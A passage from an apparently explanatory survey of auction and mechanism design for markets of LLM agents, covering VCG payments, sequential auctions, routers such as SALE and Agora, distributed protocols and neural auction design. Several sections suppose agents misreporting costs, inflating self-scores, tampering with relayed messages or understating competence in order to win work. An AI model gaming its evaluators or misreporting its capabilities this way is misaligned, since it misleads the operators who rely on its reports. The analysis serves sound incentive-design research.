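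This distortion can arise whenever the result of one auction changes what the next one is worth to a bidder. It can also make bids too low. An agent that has read a long document for one step can do the next step at lower cost, so it may bid below its cost for the first step and recover the loss on the second. VCG avoids both distortions by collecting all the reports before it assigns anything.

### Reselling unfinished work

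In many workflows nobody can auction all the tasks at once, because the later ones take shape only when the earlier ones are done. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, turns such a job into a chain of sales. An agent buys the unfinished work in an auction, does one step and sells the result in the next auction. The agent that completes the job collects the final reward. For each step,

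profit = resale price (or final reward) − purchase price − cost of running the model.

Bids here are offers to buy, so the highest bid wins and shading means bidding low. An agent whose output will attract high offers can afford to pay more for its input, and these payments pass the final reward back to the agents that did the early steps.

Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that second-price auctions can lead such a chain to the best sequence of steps, but their proof makes two assumptions. The first is that agents consider only the current purchase and resale. An agent that deliberately loses one auction because it expects to do better in another, as A did, violates this. The second is that every agent has an exact clone, so that the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives the full value of its work. *Decentralized LLM Workflows* argues that such perfect competition would drive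 agents out of the market, because the winner would pay exactly what the work is worth to it and earn nothing. No owner would choose to clone its own agent, either.

The experiments compare three payment rules under weaker competition:

- Under the second-price rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid, the seller receives the highest, and the platform covers the difference.
- A "credit-conserving" version gives the seller only the second-highest bid, so it needs no subsidy.
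- Under the first-price rule, the buyer pays its own bid and the seller receives it.

Only the first-price agents could shade their bids. Under the other two rules, the researchers fixed each bid at the agent's estimated value, so the results don't show whether agents free to misreport would have bid truthfully.

A first-price agent bids its estimated value multiplied by a shading factor between 0 and 1. A small neural network learns both the estimate and the factor, while the language model that does the work stays unchanged. The study tests four ways of setting the factor. Mirror Descent lowers it after a win and raises it after a loss. Thompson Sampling keeps a probability distribution over the lowest factor that would win, and draws its factor at random from that distribution. The Bayes-Optimal bidder uses the same distribution to pick the factor with the highest expected profit. PPO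 tries different factors and favours those that earned more than its recent average.

How far agents shade their bids depends on how much competition they face. In a simulated translation market, each agent translates between one pair of languages and a finished job earns $1. With only one agent per pair, many auctions have a single serious buyer, and under the first-price rule that buyer bids almost nothing. Sellers then can't cover their costs and drop out, which leaves more buyers without rivals, until no jobs get done. The credit-conserving rule fails in the same way. The second-price rule keeps sellers in business only through subsidies, which in one case came to $0.88 for a single sale.

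Adding a second agent for each pair, with somewhat different costs, makes the first-price market work again if the agents use Mirror Descent or PPO. The other two methods need more competition. Thompson Sampling draws too low a bid about half the time. The Bayes-Optimal bidder can get stuck, because when a low bid loses as predicted, the loss gives it no information about how much higher to bid. With four agents per pair, all four methods work.

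The study then had language models carry out real tasks. In its News Market, two rival agents sell searches of each of four separate document collections, and another agent writes the answer. In HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, ten agents hold one paragraph each, and two of the paragraphs contain the needed facts. The baseline is a single model that decides every step itself.

| Method | News Market: success | Cost per task | HotpotQA: success | Cost per task |
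|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price market, Mirror Descent | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| First-price market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| Single controller, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Single controller, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

The Mirror Descent market performed almost as well as the larger model on news at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA it only matched the small model working alone, at eight times the cost. The PPO market did worse than the small model on both. Its agents begin by bidding about half their value, which earns good margins while rivals bid low. When competition increases, even a winning bid earns less than the agent's past average, so PPO training pushes its bids lower still. Agents can therefore harm the market by bidding lower than is in their own interest.

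Much of the routing also happens outside the auctions. In both of these tests, a separate language model scores how useful each agent would be at the current step, from 0 to 10, and the agents base their bids on the scores. In the News Market, the scoring model's instructions require a score of 0 or 1 for the answer-writing agent until the facts have been gathered. Because so much is decided centrally, these results are weak evidence about markets in which agents have important private knowledge.

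*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* limits how much shading can reduce the value of the winning agent in a single auction, assuming each bidder's strategy is a best reply to the others'. On average, the winner is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best agent would be worth. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average top value, the guarantee rises by α/e, which brings it to about 82% when α is one half. The paper also gives a practical reason to tolerate shading, which is that the winner of a first-price auction knows what it should pay, while the winner of a second-price auction has to trust the platform about the other bid.

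### Markets with private information on both sides

The second-price chain needs a subsidy for the same reason that VCG runs a deficit when a buyer trades with a seller. To keep both honest, VCG gives each of them the whole gain from the trade, so together they receive twice what the trade produces. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades are lost, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows.

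If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, VCG needs an average subsidy of 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade. A market without a subsidy might let the two trade at a price halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, but both then misreport. Chatterjee and Samuelson found a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other: a buyer with value v bids (2/3)v + 1/12, and a seller with cost c asks for (2/3)c + 1/4. If the value is 0.8 and the cost 0.6, the bid is about 0.62 and the asking price 0.65, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. With these strategies, they trade only when the gain is at least 1/4, and about 16% of the possible gain is lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised rule does better in this case.

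*IEMAS* has clients on one side and serving agents on the other, and it promises both honesty and a balanced budget. From its predictions for each pair of request and agent, a central hub finds the matching with the greatest total value minus cost, and charges each client

price = cost of serving the client + value that other clients lose because of it.

Suppose an agent has one free slot and a cost of 3, and two clients value its answer at 10 and 7. The client with the higher value gets the slot. If that client were absent, the other would have gained 7 − 3 = 4, so the winner pays the agent's cost plus this lost gain, 3 + 4 = 7. The agent receives 3 and the hub keeps 4. The hub doesn't run a deficit because a client can only take slots away from others.

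This doesn't contradict the theorem, because *IEMAS* assumes that the serving agents' costs are honest. The hub calculates an agent's cost by multiplying the tokens it processes by its token prices, and the proof of truthfulness covers only clients. Yet *IEMAS* promises truthful capability reporting in its abstract and lists misreporting by providers in its introduction as one of the problems to be solved. Even if token counts are verified, an agent can quote token prices well above what the work costs it. In the example, the agent could quote 6.9 instead of 3. The same client would still get the slot and pay 7, but the agent would now receive 6.9 of it. For the serving agents, this is a pay-as-bid auction. *IEMAS* mentions that VCG-style payments for agents could be added, but these would bring back the need for a subsidy.

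The paper also simulates 100 rounds in which some participants bid honestly and others always bid high, always bid low or bid at random. The honest bidders earn the most, but this is a weak test because the three alternatives are crude. An agent that adjusted its price to the demand for its slots might do much better. The savings in *IEMAS* come from sending follow-up questions to an agent that still has the conversation in memory. It cost 27% less than the cheapest competing router on one set of conversations, but 3% more on another.

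### Auctions in which nobody is paid

Some recent systems use the word "auction" for a way to choose among models. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, split a question into parts and ask each candidate model how confident it is that it can handle a part. The system corrects the answer using the models' past record of overconfidence and computes the bid itself:

bid = (corrected confidence)^γ − β × cost.

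The cost term is a number between 0 and 1 based on the model's known price and speed, γ softens differences between high confidences, and β sets the weight given to cost. The highest bid wins. In the main comparisons β is 0.001, so cost can only break near-ties, and otherwise the more confident model wins. Agora answered 71.9% of a sample of 2,000 exam questions correctly, compared with 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone. On 30 competition mathematics problems it scored 93.3% against 89.5%, a difference of about one problem.

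*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests SALE, a system in which models bid for a task by submitting a short plan, on 753 search and coding tasks. SALE estimates each plan's cost from its length and the model's token price, and its value from a statistical measure of the text and scores of 0 to 5 from all the competing models, including the one that wrote it. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Models cheaper than the provisional winner may then revise their plans after seeing examples of past winning and losing bids. With four sizes of one model family, SALE solved 67.3% of the search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest model alone, and cut the price per token by 42%. On coding, it solved 61.1% compared with 58.4%, at a price 25% lower.

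Neither SALE nor Agora pays its bidders. The models don't keep a balance, and they gain nothing by winning a task. Fradkin and Krishnan describe strategy auctions as "not a literal market mechanism" because the agents do not price their own costs and chances of success under an incentive-compatible rule. This is not a problem for SALE or Agora as routers, because a company that runs all the models needs good estimates from them and can check those estimates against the results.

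We can't tell whether such a system is incentive compatible until someone specifies what an agent gains, because the definition compares the agent's utility from an honest report with its utility from a false one. If utility is payment minus cost and there is no payment, every agent does best by losing, and a model in Agora should claim no confidence at all. If outside firms supply the models and earn a margin on every task they receive, each firm wants to win as often as possible.

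SALE would be easy to exploit in that case. A supplier could have its model write a short plan, which makes the work look cheap, and then use as many tokens as it liked. It could also have the model give its own plans a 5 and its rivals' plans a 0. Alazraki and colleagues found that SALE performed worse without the models' scores for their own plans, so these scores are useful as long as the models have no stake in the result. The models already face mild pressure to write plans that win, because they learn from SALE's memory, which records which plans won the auction rather than which ones solved the task. This did no harm in the experiments, where switching the memory on raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

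## Can agents run the mechanism themselves without cheating?

VCG payments make honest reporting each agent's best strategy only if somebody reliable collects the reports, finds the cheapest assignment and works out the payments. When agents have different owners, there may be nobody they all trust to do this. The information may also be too spread out for one computer to gather. The agents can then do the work themselves by passing messages and sharing the computation, but this gives them new ways to cheat.

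An agent that helps run the mechanism can raise its own payment even when it reports its own costs truthfully. In the running example, A's payment is 7, which is the least cost of the work without A (10) minus the 3 that B spends. If A computes that least cost, it can ignore the best assignment, B on task 1 and C on task 2, and submit the same pair with the tasks swapped, at a cost of 15. A's payment then rises to 12, and to the others this looks like a poor search. A can also cheat when it relays messages. If C's report reaches the others through A, A can change C's cost for task 2 from 7 to 9. The least cost without A then becomes 12, and A receives 9.

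### Faithful implementations

Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, divide an agent's part in the protocol into revealing private information, passing on messages and computing. They call the protocol a faithful implementation if no agent can gain by departing from its instructions in any of these, whatever the agents' private costs, as long as the others follow theirs. Economists call this an ex post Nash equilibrium. It is weaker than truthfulness as defined earlier, which holds even when the others lie. That stronger property is hard to guarantee here because the other agents compute A's payment. If B and C decided to pay A one more than whatever cost it reported, A would gain by exaggerating its cost.

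Their partition principle requires dividing the computation so that the other agents can solve the problem without A, whatever A does. In the example, each pair of agents works out the least cost without the third. A still influences which assignment the group picks, but by the usual VCG argument, A does best if the group finds the cheapest one. A may also be able to change what B and C receive, but it gains nothing by doing so.

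Besides partition, the protocol can give the same calculation to two agents and have a trusted centre repeat it if their answers differ, fining whoever was wrong. It can also restrict agents to answering questions about their own preferences and check that the answers are consistent. The basic Groves scheme needs no partition, because every agent wants the group to find the best assignment and, without the "least cost without A" term, there is no other problem to sabotage.

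All these designs keep a centre that receives messages directly from each agent and enforces the result, so they reduce the centre's workload more than the need to trust it. Parkes and Shneidman also acknowledge an awkward assumption. The computation must be demanding enough to be worth sharing, yet agents must do it without reward when the answer doesn't affect them. An AI agent that pays for every token has a reason to skip such work.

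### M-DPOP step by step

*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) builds a complete algorithm on the partition principle. The algorithm handles problems with many joint decisions, where each agent cares about only a few of them, such as scheduling meetings in a large company. Without payments, an employee's agent could exaggerate its preference for 2 pm, misstate a colleague's preference while relaying it, or falsely announce that another meeting has already taken the 9 am slot.

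1. The agents pass a token around and use it to arrange the decisions in a tree. Decisions that directly affect each other go on the same branch.
2. Starting from the tips of the branches, each agent sends a table up the tree. For every combination of choices higher up that matters to its branch, the table lists the best total utility that the branch can reach.
3. The agent at the root picks the best option for its decision and announces it down the tree. Each agent below then looks up its own best choice.
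4. For each agent in turn, the others build a new tree without it, ignore anything it sends and solve the problem again.
5. Every remaining agent compares its own utility in the two solutions and reports the difference to a bank. The bank adds up the differences and charges the absent agent the total.

The last step divides the payment calculation among the agents, each of which needs to know only its own preferences. In the paper's example, the chosen outcome is worth 6, 6 and 3 to agents 1, 2 and 3. Without agent 1, the outcome would have been worth 5 to agent 2 and 6 to agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 each report how much they lose from agent 1's presence. Agent 2 reports 5 − 6 = −1, because it gains, and agent 3 reports 6 − 3 = 3. Agent 1 pays the sum, 2, which is its VCG payment, and takes no part in computing it.

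For a problem graph with n nodes and m links, the first three steps take 2m, n − 1 and n − 1 messages. Repeating them with each agent removed in turn makes the number of messages grow roughly with the square of the number of agents. The full M-DPOP algorithm avoids most of this repetition by reusing tables from the first run, but only from parts of the tree that the absent agent could not have influenced. In simulated meeting schedules with up to 100 agents, this reuse covered as much as 87% of the extra work, and for the largest problems the algorithm sent almost ten times fewer messages than the simple version.

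Those savings depend on each agent affecting only a small part of the problem. In simulated auctions of 50 goods, where each agent wanted a bundle of three, reuse fell from nearly 100% with 5 agents to about 20% with 40. The size of the tables is a more serious limit, because it can grow exponentially with the number of linked decisions. In an open market where any of 20 agents might do any of 10 tasks, the largest table could have 20¹⁰ entries, about ten trillion, unless the algorithm leaves out impossible combinations. A central allocator can solve an assignment problem with that many agents and tasks almost instantly.

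M-DPOP also needs a trusted bank, a reliable way to stop one agent from posing as several, and severe consequences for everyone if the agents fail to agree on a decision. The payments leave the group, and in some simulated problems they took up to 35% of the total utility. Simply returning the money to the agents would give them a reason to cheat again.

The assumption most likely to fail in a market is that agents are "rational but helpful", meaning they follow instructions unless breaking them makes them strictly better off. An agent gains no money by overstating the harm another agent has caused it, because the bank keeps the payment. But if the two belong to competing firms, one may want the other to pay more, and nothing in the protocol deters it from overstating the harm.

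### Robots that have no reason to lie

Robot teams often use a much lighter method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How introduced in 2009 in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Each robot builds a list of tasks by repeatedly adding the one that would raise its score most, as long as its bid beats the highest bid it has on record for that task. It then sends its neighbours its current record of the winning robot and bid for each task. If these messages show that a robot has been outbid on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because the scores of the later tasks may have depended on the lost one. The robots repeat both steps until their lists no longer conflict.

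If a task never becomes more valuable to a robot as its list grows, the total score is at least half the best possible. In the running example, let a task's score be 10 minus its cost. A, B and C all bid for task 1 at first, with scores of 8, 7 and 4. A wins, C outbids B for task 2, and the work costs 9 instead of 8. The messages are short, and no robot has to solve the whole problem.

The algorithm includes no payments and does not check the scores. This is reasonable for one owner's robots, but suppose A, B and C belonged to different firms and earned a fixed fee of 10 per task. C could claim a score of 9 for task 1 and take it from A, which would then move to task 2. C's profit would rise from 3 to 4, and the cost of the work would rise from 9 to 11. The guarantee of half the best score would still hold for the claimed scores, but it might not hold for the true ones. VCG payments would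 not fix this, because the proof that they keep bidders truthful requires the exact cheapest assignment.

A dishonest robot can also stop the group from reaching any agreement. In 2015, Mirzaei and Esposito used a formal model to check auctions of this type, in which agents pass the highest bids from neighbour to neighbour. They found that the agents could fail to reach agreement if one of them kept bidding again for items it had already lost. This result does not show how much a robot could typically gain by misreporting its scores. That gain depends on what the robot's owner earns from a task, which the original algorithm does not specify.

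### When the operator cheats

A central allocator avoids these problems but may have its own reasons to cheat. In the second-price auction for task 1, A bids 2 and the allocator owes it B's bid of 3. The allocator could tell A that somebody else had bid 2.01 and keep the difference, and A would have no way to find out.

In *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (2020), Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. They prove that when a seller wants the most revenue from one item, an auction cannot be credible, truthful and one-shot at the same time, where one-shot means that each bidder sends a single sealed bid. Any two of these properties are possible. A second-price auction is truthful and one-shot. A first-price auction is credible and one-shot, but bidders bid less than the item is worth to them.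 An auction in which the price moves step by step until one bidder is left can be both credible and truthful.

When such an auction is used for hiring, the price starts high and falls, and agents drop out when it no longer covers their costs. Suppose task 1 is worth 10 to the allocator, who knows only that each agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The best starting price is then 5. C never joins, B leaves at 3, and A should get the task for 3, which leaves the allocator a gain of 7. The allocator could pretend that B is still bidding and let the price fall to 2.5. But it knows only that A's cost is below 3, so there is a one in six chance that A would leave too and the task would go undone. The average gain would be 7.5 × 5/6 = 6.25, less than the 7 from following the rules.

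Many price steps are tedious for people but should be a minor burden for bidding software. Agents in a clock auction of this kind also report only their own costs, so it fits the restriction that Parkes and Shneidman recommend. Ferreira and Weinberg showed in 2020 that, with cryptography, two rounds can be enough under somewhat stronger assumptions about bidders' values. Bidders first submit locked bids that they cannot change, then open them, and anyone who refuses to open a bid pays a fine. An operator that invents a rival bid must therefore either open it or pay the fine.

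### Ledgers for language-model agents

Some recent designs for language-model agents replace the allocator with a blockchain contract, a program that many computers run and whose steps anyone can inspect. This is a reasonable safeguard against a dishonest operator because the contract applies the published rule to whatever reports it receives, but it does not ensure that those reports are true.

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, have each agent register a list of its skills on a blockchain. A contract then scores agents for each task:

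score = λ₁ × skill match + λ₂ × reputation − λ₃ × current workload.

Agents with higher scores are more likely to get the task. Afterwards, the contract moves the agent's reputation and skill ratings towards its measured performance. The paper says agents have no rational incentive to overstate their abilities, because their utility formula subtracts a penalty for missing skills. But it doesn't prove this, and the formula takes the skills from the agent's recorded profile, which begins as the agent's own declaration. An agent that falsely claims a required skill raises its chance of getting the task and lowers its calculated penalty.

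The main deterrent is the loss of reputation after bad work, and that deterrent may be weak. New agents in the simulation started with a reputation of 0.5, and after 50 rounds the average was 0.488. An agent with a below-average reputation would have gained by registering again under a new key, unless something outside the system prevented it.

The simulation used 20 agents and five new tasks per round, and the success rate rose from 80% to 94%. None of the agents misreported. Each task's outcome was random, with a probability calculated from the same skill profile that agents declare, so a false claim would have made success more likely. Qi and colleagues list cooperative behaviour among their assumptions. Some of their figures are also inconsistent, such as the skill match in the last round, which is 0.89 in a table and 0.765 in the text. The prototype shows that contracts can register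 agents, assign tasks and keep an audit trail, but it provides no evidence that agents would report honestly.

*AgentSociety* (Kesari and Kesari, 2026) proves a result about agents' incentives to delegate. Agents form a network, and for each task every capable agent has one vote, which it can keep or pass to a neighbour along with any votes it has received. A ledger assigns the task to the delegation chain with the most votes. Each agent whose vote was essential earns an amount based on how much its reported competence exceeds that of the agent before it in the chain. The main theorem is that an agent earns at least as much by passing its vote to a neighbour it believes to be more competent as by keeping it.

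That belief comes from what the neighbour discloses, and the neighbour has a reason to disclose little. Suppose a weak agent has a competence of 0.6 and a strong neighbour has 0.9. An agent that delegates may report its neighbour's disclosed competence as its own. If the strong agent discloses the full 0.9, the weak one reports 0.9 too, and the strong agent earns only its basic fee. If it discloses only 0.61, it still gets the vote and also collects 0.29, the difference between its true and disclosed competence. In one simulated case, an agent that disclosed 0.7 attracted four votes and earned 0.2, while disclosing 0.8 attracted nine votes but earned only 0.1. In equilibrium, agents therefore deliberately understate their competence to their neighbours.

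Agents' honesty towards the ledger depends on penalties. The proof assumes that forbidden claims bring an infinite penalty, so no rational agent makes them. In practice the penalty is finite and the ledger must be able to detect what agents can really do, which the paper does not prove is possible.

Kesari and Kesari also placed six language models among programmed agents that always played their best response. GPT-5-mini made the best delegation choice 81% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 46%. Three of the models, including GPT-5-mini, told their neighbours more than was in their own interest in some tests. They may have misjudged how much to hold back rather than been honest.

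In a separate test on existing benchmarks, the network correctly answered 65.5% of the questions in one collection. The best single agent scored 57.1%, and perfect routing would have scored 65.7%. The researchers had estimated each agent's competence from a sample of the questions, so the test shows how well the votes route work when those estimates are good, but not whether competing owners would supply such estimates.

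## Does honesty survive when the allocator is learned or approximate?

VCG payments keep agents honest only if the allocator finds the cheapest assignment. Finding it can take too long when agents bid for bundles of tasks or tasks compete for shared machines, so allocators use approximate methods. Some allocators also learn their payment rules from data, or learn how good the agents are while handing out the work. Any of these methods can give agents a reason to lie.

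### A greedy allocator

Suppose the allocator in the running example is greedy and repeatedly picks the cheapest agent-task pair still available. If every agent is honest, it gives task 1 to A at a cost of 2 and task 2 to C at a cost of 7, for a total of 9, which is one more than the minimum. Suppose it also keeps the VCG payment formula and uses the same greedy method to calculate the total cost without each agent. Without A, it would give task 1 to B and task 2 to C, at a total cost of 10. A is therefore paid 10 − 7 = 3, a profit of 1.

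Now A reports 4 for task 1 instead of 2. The cheapest pair is then B on task 1, so A gets task 2. A is paid 10 − 3 = 7 for work that costs it 5, so its profit is 2.

The lie also lowered the true cost of the work from 9 to 8. Nisan and Ronen (2011) show in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that an agent's profit under these payments is still a constant minus the total cost of the chosen assignment, with the agent's own cost counted at its true value. So an agent gains by lying only if the lie leads the algorithm to a cheaper assignment. B could do the same by reporting 1.9 for task 1, which would earn it 1 instead of nothing.

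This is less harmless than it sounds, because A has to guess C's cost to know whether the lie will help, just as it did when the allocator auctioned the tasks one after another. The problem gets worse when several agents guess at once. In an example from Nisan and Ronen, a faulty auction sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, Bob would then want to bid below Alice, and in some cases even Carol wins.

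Changing the payments would not make the greedy rule truthful. In a truthful mechanism, A's report can affect which task it gets, but not how much the allocator pays for that task. If A's costs are 2.9 and 3.5, the greedy rule gives it task 1, and A will be honest only if task 2 pays at most 0.6 more than task 1. If A's costs are 3.1 and 6.5, the rule gives it task 2, and A will be honest only if task 2 pays at least 3.4 more. No pair of payments meets both conditions. Agents with one private number are easier to keep truthful, because Myerson's payments don't require the assignment to be optimal.

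### An exact search over fewer assignments

One repair is to shorten the list of permitted assignments until the allocator can search all of it. If the allocator sets the list before seeing any reports and always picks the assignment with the lowest total reported cost, the VCG proof applies to the shorter list, and reporting truthfully is again each agent's best strategy.

Suppose the allocator considers only three assignments:

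| Task 1 | Task 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 11 |
| B | C | 10 |
| C | A | 11 |

It chooses B and C. B receives 11 − 7 = 4 and C receives 11 − 3 = 8, so each makes a profit of 1, and no agent can gain by lying. But the work now costs 10, more than it would have cost under the greedy rule with honest reports.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose B can still do task 1 for 3 and A can still do task 2 for 5, but every other pair costs 1,000. The best assignment costs 8, and the best one on the list costs 1,003. For a broad class of cost-minimising assignment problems, Nisan and Ronen prove that any mechanism that VCG payments make truthful has an algorithm that is either exactly optimal or, for some costs, arbitrarily far from optimal. The theorem assumes that costs can be arbitrarily high, so a public ceiling such as STAR's would limit the loss. It also describes only the worst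 case, and an allocator that can roughly identify sensible assignments may be able to produce a good list.

Nisan and Ronen also suggest a way to keep a fast algorithm. Along with its report, each agent may submit an appeal, which gives the allocator an alternative set of reports to try. A could report its true costs of 2 and 5, and ask the allocator to try the greedy method with 4 in place of 2. The allocator judges both results by the original reports, finds a total of 9 without the appeal and 8 with it, and uses the second assignment. A earns 2 without lying. Under fairly mild assumptions, an agent that knows of a promising lie does better to put it in an appeal, because the allocator then acts on it only if it lowers the total. This falls short of strict truthfulness, since there may be useful lies that the agent hasn't thought of.

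### A test in a market for computing services

*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (Lovén, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market where agents buy AI services that run on shared machines. Each sale uses capacity on every machine the service depends on. A greedy allocator accepts the most valuable requests first, as long as they fit. The resulting allocation is exactly optimal if the groups of services that depend on different machines are either nested or separate, as they are when the machines form a tree. It may not be optimal if two groups partly overlap.

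Suppose one machine supports services 1 and 2, another supports services 2 and 3, and each machine can handle one request. Three agents request services 1, 2 and 3, which they value at 4, 5 and 4. The greedy allocator accepts the request worth 5, which fills both machines, although the other two requests are worth 8 together. If the first agent reports a value of 5.1 instead of 4, the allocator accepts the requests for services 1 and 3. Under the VCG formula, the first agent then pays 5 − 4 = 1 for a service it values at 4, so it gains 3 by lying.

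The simulations compared three networks with the same eight nodes and the same capacities. On the tree, and on a network where every internal machine supports every service, the greedy allocator always found the optimum. Adding one link to the tree created an overlap, and the allocator then missed the optimum in 14.7% of rounds when demand was high. Even in the worst round, it achieved 95.3% of the best possible value.

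Lovén and colleagues then let one agent at a time try between 7 and 24 different reports, or more if it had more than four tasks, under VCG payments and at twenty levels of competition for capacity. On the two networks without an overlap, no agent gained more than rounding error by misreporting. On the network with the overlap, agents could gain at all thirteen levels where the greedy allocator sometimes missed the optimum, and at none of the other seven. With 90 agents and full capacity, the best misreport gained 0.151 on average and at most 0.364, when a completed request was worth roughly 0.6. Agents can therefore have a strong incentive to lie even when the allocator loses little efficiency.

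A market that set prices by supply and demand was also open to manipulation, even on the tree. Its price search stopped after 15 steps, and the market then gave any scarce capacity to the agents with the largest reported surplus. Agents usually profited by overstating their values by 10% to 30%. On the tree, the share of runs with a profitable lie rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at a tenth of full capacity.

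The study also tested a version of the shorter list, in which an intermediary reserved capacity in advance and sold only combinations without the troublesome overlap. This made the greedy allocator exact again, so VCG payments could make honest bidding the best strategy, but the market accepted about a fifth fewer requests when demand was high.

### Auctions designed by neural networks

STAR minimises the allocator's expected payments when each agent has one private number. The problem is much harder when agents have more than one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody knows the exact optimum even for two items and two bidders. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to design auctions. They have mostly tested these networks on selling items, where the allocator wants bidders to pay as much as possible.

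The best-known design is RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017). One network turns the bids into an allocation and another turns them into payments. Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(average revenue) + Σ λᵢ × gainᵢ + (ρ/2) × Σ gainᵢ²

Here gainᵢ is bidder i's average gain from misreporting, known as regret in this literature. The weights λᵢ and ρ set how heavily the gain counts against revenue, and training raises λᵢ as long as bidder i can still gain by misreporting. To estimate the gain, the program draws random values for the bidders and searches for each one's most profitable misreport. It starts from some bid and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that raises the bidder's profit.

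A low average gain from lying at the end of training does not prove that the auction is truthful, because bidders with particular values may gain much more. The search for the best lie may also stop at one that beats all similar lies but not a very different one, which would make the estimated gain too low.

You et al. measured how much the search for lies matters. RegretNet's evaluation starts from 1,000 random bids and takes 2,000 steps from each. ALGnet, a later design, uses 300 starts and 300 very small steps. RegretFormer, which *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) introduced, uses a single start. You et al. first find the best lie about each item separately by trying 1,000 possible bids for it. They then start the search from those lies and from their combination, adding random starts for RegretFormer. The table gives their results for three bidders and ten items, where each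 bidder's value for each item is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Network | Gain found by original search | Gain found by improved search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's figure for how much bidders can gain by lying holds up, but ALGnet's triples and RegretFormer's grows about seventyfold. In ALGnet, simple lies about one item gained bidders 0.0022 on average, more than the original search had found with lies about all ten items. RegretFormer appears to earn the most revenue, but the revenue figures assume honest bids, and its bidders have a strong incentive to lie.

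### Truthful by construction

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) avoids the problem by having the network produce a menu of priced options for each bidder. The menu may depend on the other bids but not on the bidder's own. The auction then gives the bidder the best option on its menu according to its report. A false report doesn't change the menu, so it can't get the bidder a better option and may get it a worse one.

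Every truthful mechanism, including VCG, has this form. In the running example, VCG lets A choose between doing task 1 for 3, doing task 2 for 7, and doing nothing. If A reports honestly, it gets task 2, which earns it the most. The greedy allocator offered A the same prices but gave it task 1 when it was honest, so A had to lie to get task 2.

When there are several bidders, their favourite options may clash, for example if two of them choose the same item. Splitting the item afterwards would break truthfulness, because a bidder could influence its share by changing what the others' menus offer them. GemNet penalises clashes during training, then adjusts prices to remove any that remain. At each point on a grid of possible bids, the adjustment makes each bidder prefer some compatible option to every incompatible one by a safety margin. This margin is large enough to cover the limited amount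 by which the network's menus can change between grid points. In the worst case, the adjustment makes everything so expensive that a bidder buys nothing.

Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, calculated an upper limit on what any truthful auction could earn. Their method assigns a weight to each constraint that stops a bidder from gaining by lying. Any weights that satisfy a balance rule give a valid ceiling on revenue, and a neural network searches for weights that make the ceiling low. Poor training would leave the ceiling higher than necessary but still valid. For two bidders and two items, again with values between 0 and 1, the results compare as follows.

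| Auction | Average revenue | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.667 | Yes |
| Separate Myerson auction for each item | 0.833 | Yes |
| GemNet | 0.876 | Yes |
| Ceiling for truthful auctions | 0.892 | |
| RegretNet | 0.908 | No; measured gain 0.001 |

RegretNet appears to earn more here than any truthful auction can, so even a measured gain from misreporting of 0.001 was enough to inflate its revenue. This doesn't always happen. The RegretNet that You et al. tested in the same setting earned 0.878. GemNet comes within 1.8% of the ceiling, so it gives up little revenue by being exactly truthful. With three bidders and two items, it comes within 3.7%. In some larger auctions it beats the networks that are only roughly truthful. With three bidders and five items, for example, it earned 3.12, compared with 2.65 for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer.

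*MenuNet* (2026) uses menus in the same way for matching markets, such as assigning people to institutions with flexible quotas. Another option is to train a network freely and check it afterwards. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) does this for small auctions, using mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method that can rule out every profitable lie. Its version of RegretNet passed the check in every reported case. For one set of ten auctions, verification took 21 to 100 minutes.

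### Learning about the agents while assigning work

An allocator may know an agent's price but not how well the agent works. Like IEMAS, it may have to learn this from the tasks it assigns. In each round, it can use the agent that has done best so far or try another that might be better. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown odds.

Suppose a copy of task 1 arrives every day, and the allocator doesn't know how often A and B succeed at it. A bids 2, B bids 3, and the allocator tries the cheaper agent first. A succeeds and gets most of the later work. Under Myerson's formula, A's payment depends on how much work it would have had at every higher bid. If A had bid 3.1, the allocator would have tried B first, and B might have succeeded and won the later work. But nobody knows whether B would have succeeded that day, so the allocator can't calculate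 what it owes A.

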